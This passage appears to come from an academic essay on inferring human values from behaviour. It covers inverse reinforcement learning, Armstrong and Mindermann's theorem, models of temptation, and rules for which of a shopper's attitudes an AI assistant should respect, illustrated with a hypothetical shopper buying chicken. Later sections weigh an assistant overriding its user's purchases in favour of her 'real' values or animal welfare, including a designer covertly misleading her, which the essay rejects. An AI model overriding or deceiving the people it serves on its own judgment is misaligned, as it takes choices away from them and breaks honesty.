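Even the lower figures are about a quarter of what people said they paid for eggs. Faunalytics cites research in which cage-free farms cost 8% to 19% more to run, so going back to cages could not save shoppers a quarter of the price. Malone and Lusk put the cost difference at about 40%. On that estimate, a return to cages would cut farmers' costs by about 29% (0.4/1.4), and the shop price by less, since it also covers transport and the retailer's costs. So the conclusion that most people would want more than they could save is plausible, but less certain than it first appears.

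The thesis suggests that Californians would want $1.12 a dozen to let cages return for everyone's eggs. That is close to the extra $1.06 to $1.37 a dozen that most Californian shoppers declined to pay for their own cage-free eggs in 2018. This fits both the public-good explanation and the common finding that people demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it.

When the researchers asked Californians to imagine paying $8.11 for a dozen eggs rather than the $4.58 they reported paying, the average saving they wanted before they would vote for repeal doubled, from $1.71 to $3.41. Concern for hens can't easily explain this change, because a cage is just as bad for a hen when eggs are expensive. Some respondents probably picked a percentage that sounded reasonable instead of working out what the ban was worth to them. Ignorance doesn't seem to sustain the bans, however,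 because people who knew more about how common intensive farming is wanted a larger saving.

All this evidence concerns eggs, which are cheap. If a law replaced Helen's £4 chicken with the £11 one and she kept buying one a week, she would pay £364 more a year. Californians' willingness to accept a cost of perhaps $20 doesn't show that she would accept one of £364. Before her assistant treats her support for a ban as evidence of what she would give up for chickens, it should tell her the figure and ask whether she would still vote for the ban.

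## What behavior can and cannot show about values

Ruth buys cheap eggs and votes to ban them, and both choices follow from the same values. People with very different values can also buy the same chicken every week. An assistant that learns from receipts has to infer values from purchases, and computer scientists have studied how far that is possible.

### Inferring values from choices

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, and a program learns by trial and error to score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes what someone does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that economists had already developed much the same mathematics. It also describes how Google Maps used the method on 110 million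 trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

The method requires an assumption about how rationally people choose. Researchers usually assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip at random. Suppose Helen chooses each week between chicken and lentils, and leave price aside. If *t* is the extra pleasure she gets from chicken and *a* is the weight she gives to the harm to the bird, then

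probability of buying chicken = 1/(1 + e^(−β(*t* − *a*))).

The number β measures how rational she is. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks the option she values more.

When β is 1, Helen buys chicken 73% of the time if taste matters to her one point more than the bird does, and 27% of the time if the bird matters one point more. One purchase therefore favors the first possibility by about 2.7 to 1, and 150 in a row favor it by about 10⁶⁵ to 1. The program then assigns a probability of almost 1 to Helen valuing taste above animals.

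The program is this certain because it treats every slip as random. If something such as a craving or a false belief pulls Helen the same way every Saturday, the program mistakes that pull for a value. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) showed that treating a systematically biased person as rational apart from random slips can be worse than ignoring her behavior and keeping one's initial guess about what she wants.

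Some ambiguity remains even if Helen is perfectly rational. One reward function might give her 5 points for eating a roast on Sunday, while another gives her 5 points for buying the chicken on Saturday and none for eating it. As long as she eats every chicken she buys, both predict the same purchases. But if the family goes away for the weekend, an assistant using the second function would still order a chicken and leave it to rot. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows more generally that behavior alone can't rule out reward shifts of this kind, in which a person gains points on entering a situation and gives them back on leaving it.

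More varied observations can reduce this ambiguity. Helen's shopping before a weekend away would settle the question about Saturday and Sunday. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a rational person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her reward function, apart from a constant.

### Why any values can fit any behavior

More observations don't solve the problem if Helen may be irrational in unknown ways. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides the source of a person's behavior into two parts. The reward function is what the person values. The planner contains all their rationality, biases and mistakes, and it turns the values into actions, which are all an observer sees.

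A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose Helen prefers either chicken or lentils, and has one of four planners:

| Planner | What she buys if she prefers chicken | What she buys if she prefers lentils |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she prefers | Chicken | Lentils |
| Picks what she likes less | Lentils | Chicken |
| Always picks chicken | Chicken | Chicken |
| Always picks lentils | Lentils | Lentils |

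She buys chicken in four of the eight cases, two in each column. If the assistant thinks all eight are equally likely beforehand, seeing her buy chicken leaves the odds that she prefers it at one to one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 is the general result that, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. The proof is trivial, as they say, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behavior. Helen's receipts are therefore compatible with her wanting chickens to suffer as much as possible.

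The theorem covers everything a person would do in every possible situation. So even an assistant that could predict everything Helen will do could not infer her values from those predictions alone. Perfect prediction would not make it helpful either. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender that had information on both what its users enjoyed and which tricks worked on them. Users watched about 77% of its picks to the end, but they would have been better off doing something else. When a recommender chose what users would most enjoy, they finished only about 46% of the videos but were better off.

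Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd accounts that fit anybody's behavior. Applied to Helen, they are:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces her usual behavior anyway.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and her planner is perfectly rational.
- She values doing anything except what she does, and her planner always makes the worst choice.

If the assistant believed Helen values nothing, it could order anything. If it believed she values everything she does, it would count her locking herself out of the house as a success. If it believed she hates everything she does, it would try to stop her from living her normal life.

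An assistant that can't rule out any reward function also can't ensure low regret by acting cautiously. Regret is the difference between the best result Helen could have had, by her own values, and the result she gets. Suppose she might rate chicken 1 and lentils −1, or the reverse, so the worst possible regret is 2 points. If the assistant orders chicken with probability *q*, its average regret is 2*q* if she wants lentils and 2(1 − *q*) if she wants chicken. Whatever *q* is, one of these is at least 1, half of the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this bound from a 2017 paper by Everitt and others. The bound describes the worst case among all conceivable values, so an assistant wouldn't necessarily do this badly with an ordinary shopper.

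### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle gives us little reason to reject the absurd accounts of Helen, because they are very simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward function together fit Helen's behavior, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behavior, so no such account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. Each absurd account is hardly longer than that program, since it adds only a line or two, such as "whatever she does is worth one point".

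A sensible account seems to need more, because it has to specify which of Helen's choices are mistakes and how large each one is. People disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and others in which people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational. They conclude that a sensible account contains information that isn't in the behavior, so a preference for short programs would count against it.

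They present this last step as a conjecture. Its weak point is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the sensible account could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. They assume a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely.

Another of their arguments assumes much less. Any account of Helen can be rewritten with a minus sign in front of her values and another in her planner, which then reverses the values again before acting on them. A weak-willed woman who wants chickens to live well becomes a woman who wants them to suffer and whose planner reverses her wishes. She buys exactly the same things, and the two minus signs barely lengthen the program. In any language where a minus sign adds little to a program's length, simplicity does little to distinguish an account of someone's values from its exact opposite.

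The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories give the same predictions, so no experiment could distinguish them, and physicists can ignore the difference. With values the difference matters, because an assistant acts on them. In a reply to the essay, a reader gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning but may really want to quit. By the same reasoning, someone who has never tried heroin may really want it and be making a mistake by avoiding it, since he would behave as if he wanted it once he had tried it.

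### Four explanations of the same receipts

The accounts of Helen that people take seriously raise the same problem as the absurd ones. Each of the four shoppers below buys the £4 chicken every week:

| Shopper | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-lover | A roast more than a chicken's welfare | Rationally |
| Weak-willed animal-lover | A chicken's welfare more than a roast | Gives too much weight to pleasures close at hand |
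| Misinformed shopper | The welfare of any animal that can suffer much, more than a roast | Rationally, but believes that chickens feel little |
| Supporter of a collective rule | An end to cheap chicken for everyone, more than her own roast | Rationally, knowing that her household alone would spare few birds |

Suppose the assistant's designer starts with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for these four accounts, and each account predicts that Helen buys chicken 98% of the time. Because they all predict her purchases equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged, as with the shopper who would give up meat if most people did. After 150 chicken purchases in a row, the probabilities are still 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The noisily rational program reached odds of 10⁶⁵ to 1 from the same receipts only because its designer had excluded three of the four accounts before it started.

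The four might not all buy chicken equally often, since a weak-willed shopper should sometimes resist, and small differences add up. If she buys chicken 95% of the time and the taste-lover buys it 98% of the time, 150 chicken purchases in a row favor the taste-lover by about 100 to 1. But if temptation is a little stronger, she also buys chicken 98% of the time and the advantage disappears. How strongly the receipts count against weakness of will therefore depends on how strong the designer thought temptation might be.

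The assistant also has the conversation in which Helen said she hates what happens to chickens. But talking is behavior too, so the planner has to explain what she says as well as what she buys. An animal-lover who speaks sincerely but is weak-willed when she shops would produce both the receipts and the conversation. So would a taste-lover who shops according to her values and says what sounds kind. If the assistant asks Helen which she is, either kind of person would give the same answer.

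Researchers have the same problem when they try to test these methods on real people. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has an independent record of a real person's values to compare the results with. If researchers asked people to report their values, they would have to assume which biases affect the reports.

Theorem 1 concerns only behavior, so looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and bets that it will win. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. A short program for either motive would produce the same bet. Reading Alice's program would show which motive she had only if its parts mean what their labels suggest, and the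 parts of a human brain are not labeled.

### Normative assumptions

People make judgments like this all the time, and they often agree. For example, people who see a man slip on the ice don't conclude that he wanted to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others value and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

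Some of Gorman and Armstrong's examples seem too obvious to state, such as that a red-faced person shouting insults is angry and that this is not a good thing. Others are controversial, such as that moral values matter more than preferences based on taste. If Helen's concern for chickens is a moral value, that rule would settle her case, and nobody could use her receipts to refute the rule.

The theorem only rules out learning values from behavior without any assumptions. A few weak assumptions might be enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find them. For example, almost everyone would accept that Helen is not trying to do the opposite of what she wants. That assumption excludes the reversed accounts but none of the four shoppers in the table.

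### The vegetarian cafe and the donut store

A program can reach conclusions quite different from those of noisy rationality once its designer allows for particular biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assume that people may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation, but are otherwise noisily rational. They model temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is *d* steps away has its value multiplied by

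1/(1 + *kd*),

where *k* sets how impatient the person is. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so she takes $100 now instead. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because $110/32 is slightly more than $100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues apply this to someone walking to lunch. Suppose a donut gives her 10 points at once and takes away 8 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian cafe gives her 2 points at once and 6 more one step later. The meal is worth 8 points in total and the donut 2. The donut store is on the shortest route to the cafe, two steps before it.

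| Where she is | Discounted value of the donut | Discounted value of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the donut store | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| At the door of the donut store | 6.00 | 2.17 |

A walker sets out for the cafe and ends up with a donut. Evans and colleagues call her Naive if she doesn't foresee this. A Sophisticated walker with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the donut.

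They then showed their program where one person went for lunch on three occasions. She went to a donut store twice and took the long route to the cafe once. The program put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 0.59 (± 0.05). A program that did not allow for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe trip as a random slip. The detour is evidence that she preferred the cafe, because someone who prefers donuts has no reason to walk further to avoid them.

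The program's estimate is not much above one half, and human judgments only weakly support it. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is close to an even split. When people in another experiment didn't know whether the walker had correct information, both they and the program favored explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences over temptation. For example, the walker might not have known about a closer donut store. So even in a world with a handful of restaurants, people can't easily tell a weak-willed person from a misinformed one.

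Evans and colleagues also had to decide which of the walker's attitudes to call her preference. They chose the undiscounted values, so they count the pull of a nearby donut as a bias rather than as something she wants. The walks can't show that this choice is correct, though most people would probably agree with it. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) explains how economists make this choice explicit. They describe how a person decides, including her impatience, and then use a separate standard, with a discount rate that the evaluator chooses, to judge whether she is better off.

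### When the bias is known and the values still aren't

Knowing exactly how someone discounts the future may not be enough to recover her undiscounted values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a person who can join a gym and then either exercise or go home. Call her Anna, and compare her with Ben, who enjoys exercise a little but has a bad knee that hurts afterward:

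| Person | Joining | Exercising | Afterward | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1 | −16 | +30 | +13 |
| Ben | +1 | +4 | −10 | −5 |

Going home is worth 0 to both. If *k* is 1, exercising is worth −1 to Anna when she is at the gym (−16 + 30/2) and −1 to Ben (4 − 10/2), so both go home. Beforehand, joining looks worth 1 point to each of them. Anna expects to exercise (−1 − 16/2 + 30/3), while Ben expects to join and go home. If both are Naive and noisily rational, Anna is as likely as Ben to make any given choice. But an assistant correcting for their impatience should encourage Anna to exercise and leave Ben alone.

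Skalse and Abate prove that some pair like Anna and Ben exists in nearly every environment, even for an observer who has unlimited data from that environment and knows exactly how the person discounts the future. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn people's values by watching their ordinary lives and correcting for their biases.

A choice made in advance can still separate the two. If the gym asked them to commit to a session a month ahead, Anna would accept, because the benefit is larger than the effort and both would be far away. Ben would refuse. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes a similar method for people who say they value privacy but give their data away. Delaying the rewards helps show whether people give in to temptation or are uncertain about what will happen to their data.

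### What more varied evidence can show

Helen's assistant could run small experiments of the same kind. It could make lentils the default, offer to lock chicken out of her orders for a price, and tell her what researchers know about chickens' minds. A binding vote would show how she chooses for everybody at once. The table shows what each shopper would most likely do, including one who buys chicken purely out of habit:

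| Shopper | Lentils are the default, and changes close two days ahead | Pays £1 to lock chicken out for a month | Binding vote on a ban | Then learns that chickens suffer more than she thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste-lover | Changes to chicken | No | Against | Still buys chicken |
| Weak-willed animal-lover | Keeps lentils | Yes | For | Still buys chicken |
| Misinformed shopper | Changes to chicken | No | Against | Stops buying chicken |
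| Supporter of a collective rule | Changes to chicken | No | For | Still buys chicken |
| Habitual shopper | Keeps lentils | No | Either | Still buys chicken |

The 150 receipts could not distinguish between the first four shoppers. Suppose the assistant considers only those four, starts with 25% for each, and expects each prediction to be right 90% of the time. Helen then changes the default back to chicken, votes for the ban, and goes on buying chicken after learning more about chickens. These three observations raise the probability that she supports a collective rule to 81%. The probability falls to 9% each for the taste-lover and the weak-willed animal-lover, and to 1% for the misinformed shopper.

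The 81% depends on which shoppers the designer included. A fifth shopper, a taste-lover who votes for the ban because doing so makes her feel virtuous, would fit all three observations as well as the supporter of a collective rule does. If all five shoppers started at 20%, those two would end up at about 45% each.

Another experiment could separate these two. If Helen's vote decided the result and the ban would cost her £364 a year, someone voting only to feel virtuous should vote no. But the designer could then describe a sixth shopper who also fits that result, and by Theorem 1 no series of tests will eliminate every alternative. The remaining alternatives would become stranger and stranger, and most people would eventually dismiss them using their own judgment of what is strange, because the data can't rule them out.

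### Learning from people with biases

Researchers are still developing programs that allow for human error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that biases in human ratings make it harder for AI systems to learn what people value, and calls learning a model of those biases an ambitious approach. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the values of people with limited rationality, and conclude that strong assumptions are unavoidable and often hard to verify.

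Chan and colleagues found in simulations that some biased people reveal more about their values than rational people do, when the learner has a correct model of the bias. In one example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not she cares much about speed, while a short-sighted driver overtakes only if she does. Even a rough model, with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, did better than a model that treated people as noisily rational. Unlike the simulated learner, though, Helen's assistant doesn't know what kind of bias to look for.

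Some newer methods use more than the choice itself. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds how long people take to decide, which lets a program learn from fewer choices. A fast choice usually suggests a clear preference, but Helen may reach for her usual packet just as fast out of habit. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) discusses earlier work that infers people's values and their mistaken beliefs together. An assistant would need to do this to recognize the misinformed shopper.

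People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero, it can learn which option is best for her, but not how much better it is than the others. Learning that requires a stronger assumption, such as that she becomes noisily rational about her true values. Even the weaker assumption fails for a weak-willed animal-lover, who could make the mistake of eating chicken every Saturday for fifty years. An observer who relied on that assumption would wrongly conclude that she likes chicken best.

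Horter and others work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from an AI system and a program learns a reward function from their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, changed the usual noisy-rationality formula by giving each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability *D* that a bias influenced the choice, and then

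β = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(θ − *D*))),

where θ is the threshold for suspicion and *k* sets how sharply β falls around it. If θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, while one with a 90% probability gets 0.02 and hardly counts. In their tests, about three quarters of the training choices favored the biased answer. The systems they trained still preferred biased answers less often than systems trained in the usual way.

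Those tests used questions for which researchers know which answer is biased, such as whether a coin that has landed heads five times is now more likely to land tails. Nobody knows whether Helen's purchases or her statements about chickens are biased. If a language model checked for temptation, it would give her receipts a low β, and the assistant would learn mostly from what she said about chickens. If it checked for politeness instead, it would give her statements a low β, and the assistant would keep ordering the £4 chicken.

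## Which attitude a value learner should respect

The assistant's designer can't tell from Helen's behavior alone whether her purchases or her words are the better guide to her values, and so needs some other reason to choose between them. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values, have suggested several rules for choosing. Five of them are worth applying to Helen's case, and they would not all lead the assistant to choose the same groceries.

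### What people buy

In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Barnett (2023) predicts that if researchers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them, people will mostly use those systems to increase their own consumption. As evidence, he cites 2019 figures in which only 3.1% of a typical American household's spending went to charity and other voluntary gifts. He also points to meat, which most people happily eat even though many privately admit that they don't like causing animals to suffer.

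A company could build an AI system kinder than its customers, but Barnett thinks few people would buy it, just as few employers would hire someone who insisted on working for all sentient life. If Barnett is right, Helen's assistant will order the £4 chicken, because if it refused, she would switch to a rival that would.

The forecast may underestimate other pressures on companies. Under pressure from campaigners, many food companies promised to buy only cage-free eggs at a time when few shoppers chose them. Some people would also pay for software that held them to an exercise plan, so demand for AI systems won't come only from people's cravings. But even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that the assistant should order the £4 chicken, and Barnett doesn't say that it should. He thinks aligned AI might do more harm than good, partly because people could use it to satisfy their wants in ways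 that cause great suffering.

There are separate reasons to defer to people's choices. Helen is spending her own money on food for her own kitchen, and an assistant that overrules her in the name of her "real" values treats her like a child. Her purchases also cost her money, while telling a pollster that she cares about chickens is free. Revealed preferences are practical, too. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) wants to replace them with a better measure, but accepts that they are hard to displace because they are simple, robust and detailed, and researchers can use them almost anywhere.

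But choices reflect people's circumstances as well as their values. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) notes that people may have few options, be giving up one value for another, or have adapted their wants to what they can get. An assistant makes Helen's choices even weaker evidence of her values, because it drafts the orders she approves.

A defender can give up the claim that purchases reveal values and rely on autonomy alone. Helen is entitled to buy a cheap chicken whatever she thinks of it, so the assistant has a good reason to order one when she asks. But she usually asks the assistant to do the weekly shop and leaves the details to it. Respect for her autonomy then gives it a reason to ask her what to buy, but no particular reason to copy last week's order.

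### What people endorse now

Perhaps the assistant should go by what Helen would sincerely endorse today, without first trying to change her mind. This standard may favor chickens less than it seems to. One reply to Barnett is that he exaggerates the conflict between what people buy and what they believe. Only a small share of people think eating meat is wrong. Even if most people would come to think so after long reflection, that is not what they value now.

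The polls support this for meat in general, which most people find acceptable, but not for the £4 chicken, because most British adults object to factory farming. If Helen agrees with both majorities, the assistant should keep buying chicken but look for birds that weren't factory farmed.

But she may also endorse feeding her family for less than £80 a week, and then the assistant has to determine which endorsement takes priority. The answer depends heavily on how it asks. Helen might say yes to "Is it wrong to rear chickens like this?" and no to "Are you doing wrong by buying one?" She might have had no opinion on the second question until the assistant asked it.

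Eating meat may also have shaped the views people now use to excuse it. *Unpalatable truths* reports a series of studies in Britain and the United States in which people more committed to eating meat were more inclined to avoid information about the minds of food animals, but treated information about companion animals' minds much as others did. The studies show an association, so they can't establish that wanting meat causes the avoidance. But if Helen approves of her purchases partly because she has avoided learning about chickens, her approval is a poor guide to what she would think if she knew the facts.

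An argument for present endorsement is that nearly all moral views have a history like this. A vegetarian may have picked up her views from a boyfriend. If the assistant ignored every attitude with a doubtful origin, it would have few left to act on, and the designer's attitudes would fill the gap. It seems more sensible to start from what Helen thinks now and set aside only the attitudes she would want to disown.

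### What people think of their own motives

Stuart Armstrong proposes a rule of this kind in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. An AI system would begin with a person's revealed preferences and correct them using her meta-preferences. Some of these concern factors that influence her decisions against her wishes, such as a prejudice she would like to lose. The others concern how she would like to decide, for example by sticking to a plan from one day to the next. The central rule is that something counts as a bias only if the person herself, at some level, endorses calling it one.

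Suppose the assistant could split Helen's weekly choice into parts. Her craving favors chicken over lentils by 4 points, and her wish to please her family favors it by 2. Her concern for the bird favors lentils by 3. She therefore buys chicken, by 3 points. What the assistant should order depends on her view of these motives:

| Helen's view of her motives | What still counts | Chicken's lead over lentils | Order |
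|---|---|---|---|
| Disowns her craving | Family and concern | −1 | Lentils |
| Disowns her concern as a leftover from childhood | Craving and family | +6 | Chicken |
| Has no view about either | All three | +3 | Chicken |

The last row matters most, because many shoppers have probably never asked whether they want their craving to count. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which desire wins, is in the same position. In both cases the assistant has nothing to correct, so it treats the person's purchases as her values, as it would if it deferred to what she buys.

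A general meta-preference can still help someone who has no view about her craving. Almost everyone would rather not act on false beliefs. If Helen buys chicken only because she thinks chickens feel little, the assistant can count that belief as a bias even if she has never considered whether it is one.

Meta-preferences can also conflict with one another, and Armstrong lets higher levels overrule lower ones. He tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard that there was also cherry. Most people would rather not let an option they don't take change their choice. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake does something similar, since her choice depends on the larger slice she leaves. She would approve of an exception for manners, and this third-level preference overrules the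 second-level one. Armstrong stops at the fourth level.

Watson's complaint that a desire about a desire is only one more desire also applies to this proposal. The result for Helen's father is uncomfortable too. Because he disowns his pity for the hen, the assistant must treat that pity as a bias and help him get on with the killing. The assistant could also steer people by how it asks about their motives. Armstrong suggests inferring a person's preferences from their behavior over the past year, which the system can no longer influence. But he admits that the problem returns when the system has to work out what the person would have endorsed if asked.

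He replies that the aim is only a set of preferences good enough for people to survive and flourish, and that the system should be conservative, staying close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly. If Helen said in passing that she wished she liked chicken less, that would not be enough for the system to remove it from her order, but an offer to pay £1 a month to lock it out might be. This caution is a fairly good answer to the worry about steering, but it doesn't protect the hen, because the father feels strongly that he ought to kill her.

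### What people would want if they knew more

A bolder rule is to give Helen what she would want if she were better informed and had thought about it longer. The best-known version for AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, an AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree.

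This is attractive on a small scale. Helen's assistant could ask what she would order if she knew how the £4 chicken had lived, and knew that farms would raise about 40 fewer chickens a year if she stopped buying one every week. She already dislikes what she saw in a documentary, so if she knew more, she would probably object to ordering this one. It is much harder to say whether she would object to killing a chicken that had lived well, because people who know a lot about farming disagree about that.

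Even the first answer depends on how the assistant does the idealizing. Helen could learn about chickens from a page of figures or by standing in a shed. The assistant could take her answer the next day or two weeks later, when she may be less upset. It could let her keep eating chicken while she thinks, or have her stop for a year in case eating it clouds her judgment. Each of these methods fits the phrase "better informed and more reflective", but they may well produce different orders.

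The answer is even less certain for humanity as a whole. Ben Millwood and Barnett argued about it in February 2024 in the forum thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. Millwood expects factory farming to end, and thinks people will eventually do enough good to outweigh the suffering they have caused. Barnett answered that he would value human control of the future more highly if he thought wealth and technology would greatly improve human values. That would require him to believe that people will reflect a good deal, and in the right way. Neither gave evidence about what meat eaters conclude after long reflection, and there seems to be very little. Persuasion trials have barely changed what people eat, but reading a leaflet involves little reflection.

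Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, complain that nobody knows how to put such an abstract ideal into practice. Helen faces a worse problem, because a designer who chooses how to idealize her wishes can also choose the verdict. A vegan designer could send her to the shed, a poultry company could give her the page of figures, and both could sincerely claim to be following her wishes.

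One solution is to act on an idealized wish only where many reasonable methods agree, and otherwise to give the real Helen the information and let her decide. This gives up most of the original ambition, but it is still useful because hardly any sensible method would leave her wanting to believe that her chicken had roamed a meadow when it had never been outdoors.

### What the assistant's job requires

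Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role, rather than match anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. People construct their preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, and those preferences shift with time and context. They are still useful as evidence about what people value.

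They argue that developers already do something like this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because they usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful. The raters are judging how well the model does a job, rather than saying which answer they would personally like.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues outline how a good general-purpose assistant would behave. It allows for being wrong about a person's preferences and doesn't assume that they carry over from one setting to another, so it wouldn't plan Helen's Christmas dinner based only on her weeknight receipts. If she finds it hard to compare a family roast with a bird's life, the assistant doesn't pretend to know which is worth more, and helps her make an informed choice. It recognizes that her values can take priority over an immediate request. It also respects other people's interests, and may refuse to help her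 harm them.

This approach lets different systems give weight to different attitudes. If Helen asks a recipe assistant how to roast a chicken, it should tell her, because her tastes are most of what matters there and arguing with her would make it a worse recipe assistant. An assistant that advises a government on cages should give little weight to grocery receipts. Ruth's receipts, for example, would mislead the government about what she thinks of a ban. Her considered judgment matters more, as does the cost to poorer households. The two systems' priorities conflict only if one of a person's attitudes has to be the real one for every purpose.

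An example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supports the distinction. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes, their answers are a fair measure of what they would enjoy but a poor measure of whether they think the company should offer it, all things considered. It might also be right to give the copyright holders a veto.

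But people can agree on the name of a job and still disagree about how to do it. A supermarket might say that a good shopping assistant finds the best price and keeps quiet about farms, while an animal charity might say that a good one warns customers about the worst farms. They would then have to settle who writes the job description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Where the parties haven't agreed on standards, the researchers suggest using those that people would agree to, but it is again hard to predict what idealized people would say. Li adds that such negotiations work only as well as the institutions that host them, so groups without good institutions may lose out.

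Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on a few norms far more easily than on how to rank everything anyone wants. That seems right in Helen's case. Shops, farmers, charities and shoppers could probably agree that an assistant shouldn't mislead her about how a bird lived, even if they never agreed on whether it should suggest lentils. This proposal gives the shopping assistant the most workable instructions of the five, although it leaves the hardest disagreement to politics.

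### Whether human attitudes are the right place to look

None of the five proposals gives independent weight to the chicken's interests. If the chicken's suffering matters in itself, it matters regardless of how Helen feels about it, even if she would feel nothing after a year's reflection. Likewise, nobody would decide whether a father may beat his son by finding out which of his attitudes toward the boy is the real one.

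The blog post *Moral Alignment* describes Ronen Bar's proposal to align AI with the good of all sentient beings. The post warns that an AI system could serve human goals well and still ignore factory-farmed animals, shrimp and insects, because many people don't seem to care much about them.

One reader correctly points out that whoever chooses this target is relying on their own values, so human attitudes decide the matter anyway. But this doesn't answer the objection. A doctor who says that smoking damages the lungs is also stating her own belief, and she still has to examine lungs to find out whether she is right.

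Another reader defends leaving animals out of coherent extrapolated volition on practical grounds. People control what AI systems will care about, so they need agreement from one another but not from chickens. Animals will get their share if the people in charge want them to have it. That explains why chickens have no vote, but the same reasoning would leave out any person too weak to cause trouble. A third participant expects that real bargaining would give heads of state and AI company staff far more weight than everyone else, and calls that unattractive.

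A better reply is that many groups believe the world must adopt their values to avoid a moral catastrophe, and their demands contradict one another. If one company may secretly overrule its customers because it is certain of its views on chickens, another may do so because it is certain of its views on blasphemy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that AI systems used to exercise power over people should follow standards that are legitimate as well as fair, and a private conviction isn't legitimate just because it is correct.

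This reply limits how a designer may act on her beliefs about animals, without implying that the beliefs are false or that animals matter only because people care about them. A designer who thinks chickens matter a great deal can publish her reasons, refuse to work on the product, make lentils the default and tell customers so, or campaign for a law. She shouldn't program the assistant to tell Helen falsely that chicken is out of stock.

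Deferring to customers isn't neutral either, since it imposes their view on the chickens. The argument from disagreement is also weaker where people mostly agree. Most British adults support protecting animal welfare by law, so an assistant that refused to buy from farms convicted of cruelty would hardly be imposing a minority's values.

### What current AI systems do

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk. The paper adds that the code encourages developers to test for such risks but doesn't require any particular test. Some companies train their models on written principles, a method known as constitutional AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a step toward standards for an AI system's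 role, though a company can write such principles without negotiating them with anyone.

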